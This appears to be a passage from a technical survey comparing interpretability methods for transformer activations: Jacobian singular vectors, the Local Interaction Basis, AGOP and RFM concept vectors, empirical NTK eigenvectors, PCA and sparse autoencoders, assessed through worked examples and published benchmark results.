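The full SVD preserves this rotation in the relation between $U$ and $V$, since $U\Sigma V^\top$ rebuilds the matrix. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) argue in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* that SVD-based analyses discard the rotation, which is true of analyses that keep only the gains or only $V$. The live projection keeps only $V$, so it identifies the directions in which pushes have consistent effects but not what those effects are.

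Fernando and Guitchounts computed a Jacobian for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using activations from 1,000 text samples, and averaged the results. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs. They conclude that trained transformers pass information through rotations at every depth.

The 98% figure is weak evidence for this, because random matrices produce nearly the same percentage. An $n \times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries has about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ real eigenvalues on average, according to *How many zeros of a random polynomial are real?*, and *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same limit for entries of $\pm1$. For $n = 4{,}096$, the dimension of the Llama and OLMo models, that is about 51 real eigenvalues, which leaves 98.8% complex. Adding the identity matrix for the residual connection shifts every eigenvalue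 by 1 and leaves the count unchanged. The count also doesn't measure the amount of rotation. For example, the pair $1 \pm 0.001i$ counts as complex but rotates vectors by only 0.06 degrees.

Better evidence comes from the overlap between the 64 input directions a layer amplifies most and the output directions they turn into. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 by chance. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. In OLMo's middle layers it averaged 0.95 before training and 0.65 afterwards, so training does separate a layer's input directions from its output directions. The effect of a sensitive direction found before an early layer will probably appear along a different direction after that layer.

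To find the directions with the largest effect, singular vectors are the right choice. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

has two eigenvalues of 1, yet it amplifies one direction by a factor of 10.1. Fernando and Guitchounts found something similar at scale when they multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 Llama layers together. The product had an effective rank of about 7, where effective rank is a smoothed count of directions weighted by squared gain. Removing the part of each layer's Jacobian that its eigenvalues don't determine, while keeping the eigenvalues fixed, raised the effective rank to 45.

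They infer that only about seven of 4,096 input directions affect the output. But a low effective rank, like a low stable rank, doesn't rule out many weaker directions that also affect it. They also ran each layer on a single activation, as if the text were one token long. The Jacobians are exact for that case, but they leave out how information moves between tokens.

### High gain and the tail of the unembedding spectrum

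Acharya and colleagues found that concept directions in final-layer activations tend towards the low-variance eigenvectors of the unembedding, which have the least effect on token scores. This may seem to conflict with the results on live subspaces, because live directions have high gain.

The two results concern different steps, since the averaged Jacobian describes the path from a middle layer to the final residual stream and the unembedding spectrum describes the step from there to the token scores. Suppose the averaged Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 5)$, the unembedding covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ with mean zero, and a concept lies along axis 2. The concept has the highest gain into the final stream, so a one-dimensional live subspace contains it, but it also lies along the unembedding direction of lowest variance. A unit push along axis 2 changes the token scores by $5\times\sqrt{1}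 = 5$ (as a root mean square over tokens), and one along axis 1 changes them by $1\times\sqrt{100} = 10$. Anyone studying effects on token scores should therefore take the SVD of $W_U J$, which can order the directions differently from the SVD of $J$.

The tendency towards the tail is also modest compared with random directions, and a subspace with two thirds of all the dimensions can contain most concept directions anyway. Acharya and colleagues report a mean Gini deviation near zero ($-0.009$) at the embedding layer and $-0.277$ at the final layer. A random direction's score depends only on the unembedding, so it is the same at every layer. The change therefore means that concept directions move towards the tail as the model processes the text.

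## Methods that combine covariance with gradients

PCA ranks directions only by how much activations vary along them, so its top direction may have little effect on later layers. The Jacobian's singular values measure only how strongly a change in each direction affects later layers, so the top singular vector may be one along which activations barely vary. Several methods avoid both errors by combining covariance with gradients.

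### Multiplying gain by standard deviation

In the three-axis example, PCA ranks axis 1 first and the Jacobian ranks axis 3 first. Multiplying each axis's gain by the standard deviation of the activations along that axis gives the effect of a typical movement on the output.

| Axis | Standard deviation | Gain | Product | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9% |
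| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 67.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 30.2% |

Axis 2, which came second in both earlier rankings, now comes first. In matrix form, the products are the singular values of $JC^{1/2}$. Their squares are the eigenvalues of $JCJ^\top$, which is the covariance of the output if the later layers are linear.

Unlike variance or gain alone, the product doesn't depend on the units of the coordinates. Suppose we divide the first coordinate by 100 and adjust the later layers to compensate. Its variance falls to 0.01 and its gain rises to 10, so PCA now ranks axis 1 last and the Jacobian ranks it first. But the network still computes the same function, and the product is still 1.

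The combined ranking is the right one for finding which normal variation in the activations affects the output most. For steering with a push of fixed size, axis 3 is still the right choice.

### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) combines covariance with gradients in a method for whole networks. The method, LIB, aims for a basis in each layer in which every feature affects as few features in the next layer as possible. It works backwards from the last layer.

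1. At the last layer, subtract the mean and use the principal components as features, without rescaling them.
2. At the layer before, write the activation covariance as $C = Q\Lambda Q^\top$ and whiten: $\tilde h = \Lambda^{-1/2}Q^\top(h-\mu)$. Drop any components with almost no variance.
3. For each data point $n$, compute the Jacobian $\tilde J_n$ of the next layer's finished features with respect to $\tilde h$. Average the products and find the eigenvectors of the result:
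$$M = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \tilde J_n^\top\tilde J_n = RSR^\top .$$
4. Rotate into these eigenvectors, drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and scale each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue:
$$\hat h = S^{1/2}R^\top\tilde h .$$
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier layer.

Whitened activations stay white when rotated, so step 3 can rank directions by their effect without undoing the whitening from step 2. In the three-axis example, $M$ is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 36, 16)$, and the final features are axes 2, 3 and 1, with standard deviations of 6, 4 and 1.

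LIB averages $\tilde J^\top\tilde J$, whereas the J-lens averages the Jacobian itself, so effects with opposite signs in different contexts can cancel in the J-lens but not in LIB. In the earlier example, effects of $+5$ and $-4$ average to only 0.5, but their root mean square is about 4.5, so LIB would rank that direction above one that always moves the output by 1. LIB therefore keeps directions that have large effects in individual contexts, but pushing along one of them may have opposite effects on different prompts.

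In a transformer, an activation can affect the next layer at every later position, so measuring these effects directly would require a separate set of derivatives for each position. Bushnaq and colleagues instead multiplied the outputs at different positions by random signs and differentiated their sum. The unwanted cross terms cancel on average. They used one random set of signs per sequence because adding sequences reduced the error more than adding sets of signs.

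### Why both matrices appear

The theory behind the method starts from weights that could change without affecting what the network does. In Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the argument is that such freedom hides the structure an interpreter wants to see. Let a layer compute $p = Wh$, and let $y_k$ be one of the network's final outputs. Then

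$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_i}\,h_j .$$

To first order, changing a weight has no effect if the activation it multiplies is always zero or if later layers don't depend on the result. The same holds for combinations of weights, so a basis without this redundancy has to drop the directions in which activations are always zero and the directions that never affect the output.

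Averaging products of these derivatives over the data gives the curvature of a loss that measures departures from the network's current outputs. If activations and Jacobians vary independently of each other, this curvature splits into an activation matrix and a Jacobian matrix, which one can diagonalise together by whitening and rotating. The theory also assumes that layers can be treated separately. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions. (The main text of the theory paper divides by the square root of the eigenvalues in the last step, but its appendix multiplies, as LIB does.)

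Combining the matrices can also recover features that are not orthogonal. Suppose two features 60 degrees apart switch on independently, each half the time. In the next layer, the first moves the output by 2 along $u_1$, and the second moves it by 1 along an orthogonal direction $u_2$. As before, PCA alone mixes the features, and whitening makes them orthogonal but gives every direction the same variance, so the covariance can't pick them out. Here the Jacobian can, because the features move the output by different amounts, and each of the two LIB coordinates depends on exactly one feature.

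This works because the next layer responds to the features with different strengths and in orthogonal directions. If the strengths were equal, the tie would remain. LIB also can't return more features than the layer has dimensions, so it still couldn't recover all three features in a plane.

### The result for linear networks

If every layer is linear, LIB provably makes each feature affect exactly one feature in the next layer, and with LIB's scaling the two features have the same value. The features at every layer are therefore the principal components of the network's output, traced back through the layers. The proof omits mean subtraction to keep the algebra simple.

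The original version of the basis, the global interaction basis, used Jacobians to the final layer instead of the next one. The two versions agree in a linear network because the next layer's features already equal the final ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried both on nonlinear networks and got similar results. In one modular-addition transformer, the global version needed 131 connections across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP to preserve accuracy, compared with 133 and 82 for LIB. The researchers chose the local version because it took less compute.

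### Tests against PCA

Bushnaq and colleagues tested LIB on two toy problems and two small language models. To measure how strongly one feature affects another, they used integrated gradients, which add up the derivatives as the activation grows from zero to its actual value. They then deleted the weakest connections and counted how many they had to keep to preserve the network's performance, since a basis that needs fewer connections should be easier to analyse.

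| Model | Did LIB need fewer connections than PCA? | Were its features better? |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Attention: in all 5 networks; MLP: in 3 of 5 | Fewer irrelevant features, but about as interpretable |
| CIFAR-10 images | In every layer of all 5 networks | Yes, for telling animals from vehicles |
| TinyStories-1M | In all attention and MLP layers | No clear improvement |
| GPT-2 small | In some early attention layers and most MLP layers | No |

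The modular-addition networks were one-layer transformers that added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. Such networks are known to represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so the features can be compared with this known representation. Bushnaq and colleagues inspected the top 25 features between the attention layer and the MLP in each of the five networks. Fourteen PCA features appeared to have no effect on later layers, compared with three LIB features.

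LIB was only slightly better than PCA at isolating frequencies. Across the five networks, a single frequency term explained over 90% of the variance in 74 of the leading LIB features and 68 of the leading PCA features. LIB's lead came entirely from one network, and PCA was ahead by 63 to 61 in the other four combined. LIB therefore improved the selection of features more reliably than it improved the features themselves.

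The image classifiers had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and were right only about 47% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With LIB, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. LIB also found one direction in each layer that did nearly all the work of separating animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several directions. In the final layer, the direction scored an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole model. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

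The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the network used the rest for something else. They replaced each image's coordinate with the average for its true category, and overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The replacement gave the network part of the answer, but this could help only because the network uses that direction to distinguish animals from vehicles. Most of the remaining variance was probably error.

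The language models gave much weaker results. In GPT-2 small, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance of the first four LIB directions, but PCA found very similar directions. Most of the other LIB directions were hard to interpret. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but this pattern didn't explain its moderate activations.

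In both bases, Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80% to 95% of the connections in GPT-2 small before the prediction loss rose by 0.1. LIB allowed slightly more deletions, although the results were noisy. Bushnaq and colleagues found no evidence that the remaining connections formed separate modules.

### Why LIB resembled PCA in GPT-2

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB's main assumption, that there are no more features than dimensions, is wrong for language models. If a language model stores features in superposition, no basis can separate them, whichever matrices one uses to compute it. They therefore suggest extending the theory to sets of directions larger than a basis.

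They also consider the amount of data. They computed Jacobians on 512,000 tokens for GPT-2 small and 10 million for TinyStories-1M, where LIB beat PCA more consistently, so more data might have helped. But they say that even raising the share of deletable connections from about 80% to 90% would not have made GPT-2 small much easier to interpret.

The two methods may also have found such similar directions because the Jacobians added little information. Suppose the average of $J^\top J$, before whitening, is $cI$, so that all directions have the same root-mean-square gain. Whitening turns it into $c\Lambda$, which is already diagonal in the principal components, so LIB returns the PCA basis. *Variance Is Not Importance* found that GPT-2's average sensitivity was roughly uniform across its 768 dimensions. If the same is true of the effects on the next layer's LIB features, it would explain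 the similarity. This is compatible with superposition, since many features that point in different directions could together produce nearly uniform sensitivity.

### The average gradient outer product

Other researchers use the same Jacobian matrix to find a concept they have chosen in advance. Let $g(h)$ be a single number, such as a predictor's estimate of whether a text contains a hallucination. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

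$$M = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \nabla g(h_n)\,\nabla g(h_n)^\top .$$

With one output, the Jacobian is the row vector $J = \nabla g^\top$, so $J^\top J = \nabla g\,\nabla g^\top$. This is the matrix from step 3 of LIB, without the whitening. The important difference is that LIB differentiates the network's own later layers, while AGOP here differentiates a separate predictor, which the user has to fit to labelled examples. AGOP's top eigenvector is the direction to which that predictor is most sensitive, but the network may not use that direction.

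Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, fitted the predictor with a recursive feature machine (RFM). It works in rounds:

1. Start with $M = I$.
2. Fit a predictor that compares a new activation $h$ with every training example $h_n$, using the similarity
$$\exp\left(-\frac1L\sqrt{(h-h_n)^\top M(h-h_n)}\right),$$
where $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
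3. Compute the predictor's AGOP and use it as the new $M$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds, then take the top eigenvectors of $M$ as concept vectors.

The new $M$ stretches distances along directions that affected the prediction and shrinks them along the rest, so the next predictor depends more on the useful directions. The activation covariance affects $M$ only indirectly, through its influence on the fit.

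If the predictor were linear, its gradient would be the same vector $w$ everywhere, and the AGOP would be $ww^\top$, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the weight vector of an ordinary linear probe. RFM can therefore improve on that probe only when the concept depends nonlinearly on the activation. For example, suppose $g = h_1^2$ and $h_1$ is equally often $1$ and $-1$. The gradient along axis 1 is $2$ or $-2$, which averages to zero, but its average square is 4, so the AGOP finds the axis. Steering along this axis would have inconsistent effects, though, because the same small push raises $g$ for half of the activations and lowers it for the other half.

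### Detection and steering with AGOP

For detection, Beaglehole and colleagues either used the best single layer or took concept vectors from every layer, projected the activations onto them, and fitted a final predictor to all the projections. These are their accuracies for detecting hallucinations with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Predictor | HaluEval | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
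| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% | 67.9% |
| RFM, best layer | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5% | 81.8% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| RFM with linear regression, all layers | 93.7% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 63.7% |

The best detector on each of the four tasks used RFM, but its lead was often less than a percentage point. RFM's advantage was clearest among single-layer detectors on the general HaluEval task, which tested whether directions learned from question answering also worked on other hallucinations. Even there, replacing linear regression with RFM added 3.4 points, while keeping linear regression and combining layers added 5.4. The differences on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild are hard to interpret because the reported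 uncertainties range from about 3 to 9 points.

Beaglehole and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to judge the texts, and it scored 65.2% on HaluEval. The comparison favours the activation-based detectors because they were trained on labelled examples of the task.

To steer, they added a multiple of each layer's top eigenvector to the activations at every token position. They report steering models towards human and programming languages, poetic and Shakespearean English, particular product ratings and dishonest answers, sometimes with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. Adding vectors for two concepts could produce both at once, such as dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. They also report that earlier contrastive methods failed to steer models towards some of the concepts. The sample outputs show that the vectors can change what a model writes, but not how much of the effect depends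 on fitting a nonlinear predictor.

An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the user must also choose which direction to steer in. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses a correlation to choose the sign. It treats RFM as one of five ways to extract a concept vector, along with differences between class means, PCA, linear regression, and logistic regression. All five use prompts with and without a prefix that invokes the concept.

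### Eigenvectors of the empirical neural tangent kernel

The weight derivatives that motivated LIB can also be used to compare inputs. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, studies the kernel

$$K_{ij}(x,x') = \sum_\mu \frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial W_\mu}\frac{\partial f_j(x')}{\partial W_\mu},$$

where $f_i$ is the network's $i$-th output and the sum is over its weights. The entry is large when a small training step that changes output $j$ on input $x'$ would also change output $i$ on $x$. In theory, if the weights barely move during training, this neural tangent kernel (NTK) determines the function that the network learns. The empirical version uses the weights after training. Most real networks fall outside the theory, so Lin treats the idea that the kernel's top eigenvectors match learned features as a hypothesis to test.

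For a single weight matrix, the kernel combines activations and gradients directly. If $h$ is the activation entering the matrix and $g_i$ is the gradient of output $i$ with respect to what leaves it, then

$$K_{ij}(x,x') = \left[g_i(x)^\top g_j(x')\right]\left[h(x)^\top h(x')\right].$$

Two inputs therefore count as similar only if their activations are similar and later layers respond to them in similar ways. LIB's theory averages the activation and gradient factors separately, which assumes they are independent. The kernel doesn't need this assumption because it keeps each activation together with its own gradient.

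An eigenvector of $K$ has one entry for each combination of input and output, so it isn't a direction in activation space. The kernel can therefore have more useful eigenvectors than a layer has dimensions. Lin tests whether an eigenvector matches a feature by comparing its entries with the feature's values on the same inputs.

That possibility matters for superposition. Lin trained toy networks to compress 50 features into 10 or 40 hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. In every case tested, the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 50th, even with 10 hidden dimensions, where PCA could return at most 10 components. The leading eigenvectors matched the 50 features almost one to one.

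Two choices made this easier. Lin's comparison used the networks' separate output for each feature to tell the features apart, but a language model has no such outputs. Some features were also more important than others in these networks, and the nearly complete match appeared only after Lin reduced the weight that the kernel gives to importance. With the weighting that the theory recommends, the leading eigenvectors mainly matched the important features.

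Lin also trained a network to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 29. Its kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. The eigenvectors in the first group spanned the waves in $a$ and $b$ that the network's first layer uses, but each mixed different waves together. Separating the waves required a further rotation, chosen to make the vectors vary smoothly with $a$ or $b$. As with PCA, the subspace was more meaningful than the individual eigenvectors.

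This first group was present before training because it follows from how the network encodes its inputs, so it can't by itself be evidence of something learned. The second group matched waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$, and it appeared when the network abruptly began to solve problems outside its training set, a transition known as grokking. This makes the second group better evidence that the kernel can detect a learned computation.

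A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition gave another close match. The top five eigenvectors for its unembedding matrix had an overlap of 3.97, out of a possible 4, with the waves in $a+b$ that the model relies on. Nothing comes after the unembedding, so the gradient factor is the same for every input. The kernel then depends only on inner products between activations, and its eigenvectors are the same as those from PCA without centring. The result therefore supports using eigenvectors but isn't evidence for adding gradients.

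Lin compares the kernel with PCA on a real language model, Gemma-3-270M. Using 1,024 short passages from children's stories, Lin tests whether any of the top 25 eigenvectors at each layer identifies a grammatical property of the next word. The kernel beat PCA on 13 of 14 properties. For example, its AUROC was 0.994 for nouns and 0.799 for plurals, compared with 0.964 and 0.718 for PCA. PCA did better on the third person, by 0.859 to 0.841.

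The comparison doesn't show how much the gradients contributed, because the kernel used activations inside the MLP layers while PCA used the residual stream. Running PCA on the same MLP activations would separate the effect of the gradients from the effect of where the activations were taken. Lin also notes that the evidence is correlational, because no experiment intervened on the model along a kernel eigenvector to see whether its behaviour changed.

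## How these bases compare with learned sparse dictionaries

Interpreting a model feature by feature requires directions that a person can label. The set should include directions for concepts the model is known to represent, and changing an activation along one of them should change the model's behaviour to match. A few directions should be enough to describe any one activation, and a second run of the method should return the same set. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the learned dictionaries designed for this kind of work, clearly beat orthogonal bases at sparse description. Results on the other criteria are mixed, and a plain difference of means often beats both when the concept is known in advance.

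### What a dictionary can hold that a basis can't

The argument for SAEs starts with geometry. For the three unit features that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, with one active at a time, a dictionary with three directions describes every activation with a single nonzero number. An orthogonal basis can put an axis along one of the features, but it then needs two coordinates for each of the others, so it uses 1.67 numbers per activation on average. Because of the tie described earlier, PCA wouldn't reliably find even that axis.

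The saving is much larger in real activations, where Noroozi and colleagues' SAEs did better with 40 directions per token than the live projection did with 1,536 dimensions. Recording which 40 directions are active in a dictionary of 16,384 takes about 400 more bits, as much as 25 numbers of 16 bits each. This brings the total to the equivalent of about 65 numbers per token, still far fewer than 1,536.

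Sparsity alone is not enough, though. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, but it would amount to a lookup table and explain nothing.

An SAE also needs no list of concepts, which is useful when we don't yet know what a model represents. Peng and colleagues argue for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. PCA needs no list either, but it favours common features, while a dictionary with tens of thousands of directions has room for rare ones too.

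Sparse dictionaries have also had some practical successes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) list three: removing bias from a classifier, finding misaligned features in a preference model, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for matching text) when labelled data was scarce. They note that each study examined a single example, with baselines of varying rigour.

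### Splitting and absorption

Training for sparsity can also produce unwanted features. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. Feature absorption can happen when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

Suppose a model represents mammals with a unit vector $m$ and adds an orthogonal unit vector $p$ for pigs, so the activation for a pig is $m+p$. With separate features for $m$ and $p$, an SAE needs two active features with a total strength of 2. With a feature along $(m+p)/\sqrt2$, it needs only one, with a strength of 1.41, and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the "mammal" feature must be inactive on pigs.

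The gaps can look arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that fires on 95% of such tokens and misses the rest. Someone who labelled the feature from its strongest examples wouldn't notice the misses. Reading a fixed direction doesn't create this kind of gap, since the inner product of $m$ with $m+p$ is still 1. Other features can interfere with the reading, though.

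Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and their features were easier for a language model to describe. But absorption worsened with size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several levels of abstraction at once. So a general feature can be harder to find in a larger dictionary, even though it has more features.

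### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

Most direct comparisons start from a known concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested 500 concepts on two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, at two layers each. For each concept they had 144 labelled training examples and about 72 test examples, including hard negatives that used a relevant word in a different sense. They measured how well each method detected the concept and steered the model towards it.

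| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA scored low on detection partly because Wu and colleagues subtracted the mean of the positive examples before taking their first principal component, which removes whatever those examples have in common. Suppose the concept shifts activations by 3 along axis 1, and unrelated variation has variance 1 along axis 1 and 4 along axis 2. The difference of means points along axis 1, but PCA on the positive examples returns axis 2. Adding an equal number of negative examples raises the variance along axis 1 to only 3.25, so PCA still returns axis 2. This would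 explain why including the negatives made no significant difference in their experiments.

A different problem with the SAE results is that the dictionaries contained much better detectors than the ones chosen by description. The 500 concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, so each had a feature described as matching it. Those features scored 0.695 on average, but the score rose to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the best feature instead. A classifier that only counted words did about as well, so the task didn't demand much understanding.

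Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help build better classifiers. They collected the 113 binary classification datasets behind the SAE Probes benchmark. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the classes. The alternatives were logistic regression on the full activation, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores of the two choices.

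In Gemma-2-9B, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having the option slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help when training data was scarce or the classes were unbalanced. Ordinary logistic regression did better on average when some labels were wrong or when the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, such as by being in another language.

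These results count against SAEs as an aid to classification, but they don't show that PCA is better, because regression on principal components was only one of five alternatives. Dense linear probes also provide little evidence about which basis is best. Rotating the coordinates changes neither the set of possible linear classifiers nor the usual penalty on the squared length of their weights, so logistic regression on all the principal components makes the same predictions as logistic regression on the original centred coordinates. The choice of basis matters only if the probe can use only a few coordinates.

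SAEs do much better under that restriction. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that every SAE clearly beat a probe on the same number of raw residual-stream coordinates, which scored 0.65. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used a public SAE for that layer and measured an accuracy of 0.72 with one feature and 0.85 with five. Karvonen and colleagues also plot a PCA baseline, but in the text they compare SAEs with raw coordinates, which are a weak baseline because nothing makes an individual coordinate meaningful. The probing gains from projecting onto the live subspace were also measured against raw coordinates.

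### Changing behaviour

Wu and colleagues scored steering by having a language model rate each output from 0 to 2 on three criteria, which were expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so failure on any one brings it close to zero. SAE features did better than principal components and worse than differences of means. In concept-by-concept comparisons against SAE features, differences of means had a win rate of 58.7% and PCA had one of 43.1%, with ties counted as half a win. All three methods were far behind prompting.

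Choosing SAE features by their detection score made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was likewise among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. The feature that best detects a concept may therefore be the wrong one to use for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) makes the opposing case.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a stricter causal test. The test starts with a hypothesis about a variable the model uses, such as the country a city is in. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces the features thought to hold the variable with their values from another prompt, and checks whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. For prompts that ask about something else, the answer should stay the same.

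The experimenters trained masks to select which principal components, SAE features or raw coordinates to replace. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the same supervision to learn directions from scratch. The table averages the percentage of correct outcomes over layers, variables and two models, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

| Task | DAS | Raw coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
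|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of cities | 65.0 | 58.7 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 48.2 |
| Science questions | 81.5 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 63.3 | 55.3 |
| Simple multiple choice | 85.8 | 74.8 | 56.8 | 65.5 | 57.0 |
| Carrying in addition | 42.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 32.0 |

Neither PCA nor SAEs are better overall. PCA leads by 11 points on science questions, and SAEs lead by 9 on simple multiple choice, where *MIB* suggests that about 100 examples were too few to compute good principal components. *MIB* ranks SAE features as the worst option other than replacing the whole activation. That ranking is too low for the city task, where SAE features beat PCA by 1 to 3 points on every attribute in both models.

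Surprisingly, raw coordinates did at least as well as both. All three columns depend on a mask trained with labels, so much of the success may come from the mask rather than the basis. SAEs have a further handicap because their reconstructions miss some information, which then can't be swapped.

No method worked well for the carry variable. Results were at chance on Gemma-2 and showed only faint signs of success on Llama-3.1. The models may not use such a variable at all, or they may represent it nonlinearly, in which case no linear basis would help.

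### Units a person can label

A language model usually writes the description of an SAE feature after reading texts that activate it. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Chanin measured a score of 0.84 on this test for the same public SAE. But the gap between 0.695 and 0.917 in detection suggests that a description can score well and still be a poor guide to the concept it names. Wu and colleagues note that the descriptions they used tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

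Interpretable features also aren't necessarily evidence that the network has learned anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs find such features in untrained networks too. If a feature is easy to label in an untrained network, the pattern must come from the text or the SAE, so a trained network's features should be compared with an untrained one's. PCA needs the same control, as in the earlier comparison of trained and untrained copies of Pythia-160M.

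Labels for SAE features can be useful. In three of their tests where a classifier had to handle a new kind of example, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight SAE features by how relevant their descriptions seemed. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on two of the three tests, by 0.024 and 0.052. SAEs also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods without SAEs could find them too, which weakens the claim that discovery requires a dictionary.

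### Stability across runs

PCA gives the same directions whenever it is run on the same activations, whereas an SAE starts from random weights, so two training runs can produce different dictionaries. This is an advantage for PCA, though a limited one, because directions with nearly equal eigenvalues can change when the sample of text changes.

Chanin measured how much seeds affect SAE benchmark scores. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design on Gemma-2-2B, with three random seeds each, and scored ten checkpoints from every run on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A comparison based on one SAE of each design may therefore reflect only differences between seeds. The experiment tested the stability of scores, not whether two runs learn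 the same features.

Some metrics are noisy even when the SAE stays the same. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features for one concept and checks whether a classifier for that concept gets worse while classifiers for other concepts don't. With 50 features deleted, the public SAE's average score was 0.094, and two single measurements would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

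With 500 features deleted, scores on this metric and on a related one, spurious correlation removal, fell during training. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that training makes the SAEs worse. Karvonen and colleagues relied partly on these two metrics to conclude that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts best, so that conclusion is less secure than it first looked.

Chanin found that the SAE Probes tests were the most reliable of those he audited. Noroozi and colleagues' matched filter SAE had a clear lead on SAEBench but little or no lead on SAE Probes, so the SAE Probes results are probably the better estimate of its advantage.

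### Concepts that need several dimensions

A concept such as "animals" has many values, and one direction may not cover them. An SAE can spread the concept over several features, but its output doesn't show which features belong together, whereas a subspace groups the concept's directions from the start.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ten methods on six such concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Most of the methods return an affine subspace, which is a subspace moved away from the origin:

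$$\{Lq+b : q\in\mathbb{R}^k\}.$$

The columns of $L$ are the directions and $b$ is the centre. To test a representation, they drew random points $s$ from it and moved the model's activation towards each one,

$$h' = (1-\alpha)h+\alpha s .$$

A good representation of animals should make the model mention many different animals. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines concept expression, fluency, instruction following and diversity.

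On Gemma-3-1B, PCA and the four other methods that fitted an affine subspace to examples of the concept scored between 1.54 and 1.59. SAE features scored 0.99, and a single difference of means scored 1.04. PCA also scored higher than SAE features on days of the week in all four models tested. Its scores ranged from 1.70 to 1.80, while those of SAE features ranged from 0.54 to 1.40.

The comparison between PCA and the SAEs doesn't isolate the quality of their directions, because the methods also differ in training data and centre. PCA was fitted to examples of the concept and centred on their mean. The SAEs were trained on general text, used examples only to select features, and were centred at the origin. The centre matters a great deal. On Gemma-3-1B, sampling around the mean in random directions scored 1.39. That baseline did much worse on the other three models, so the directions mattered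 there too.

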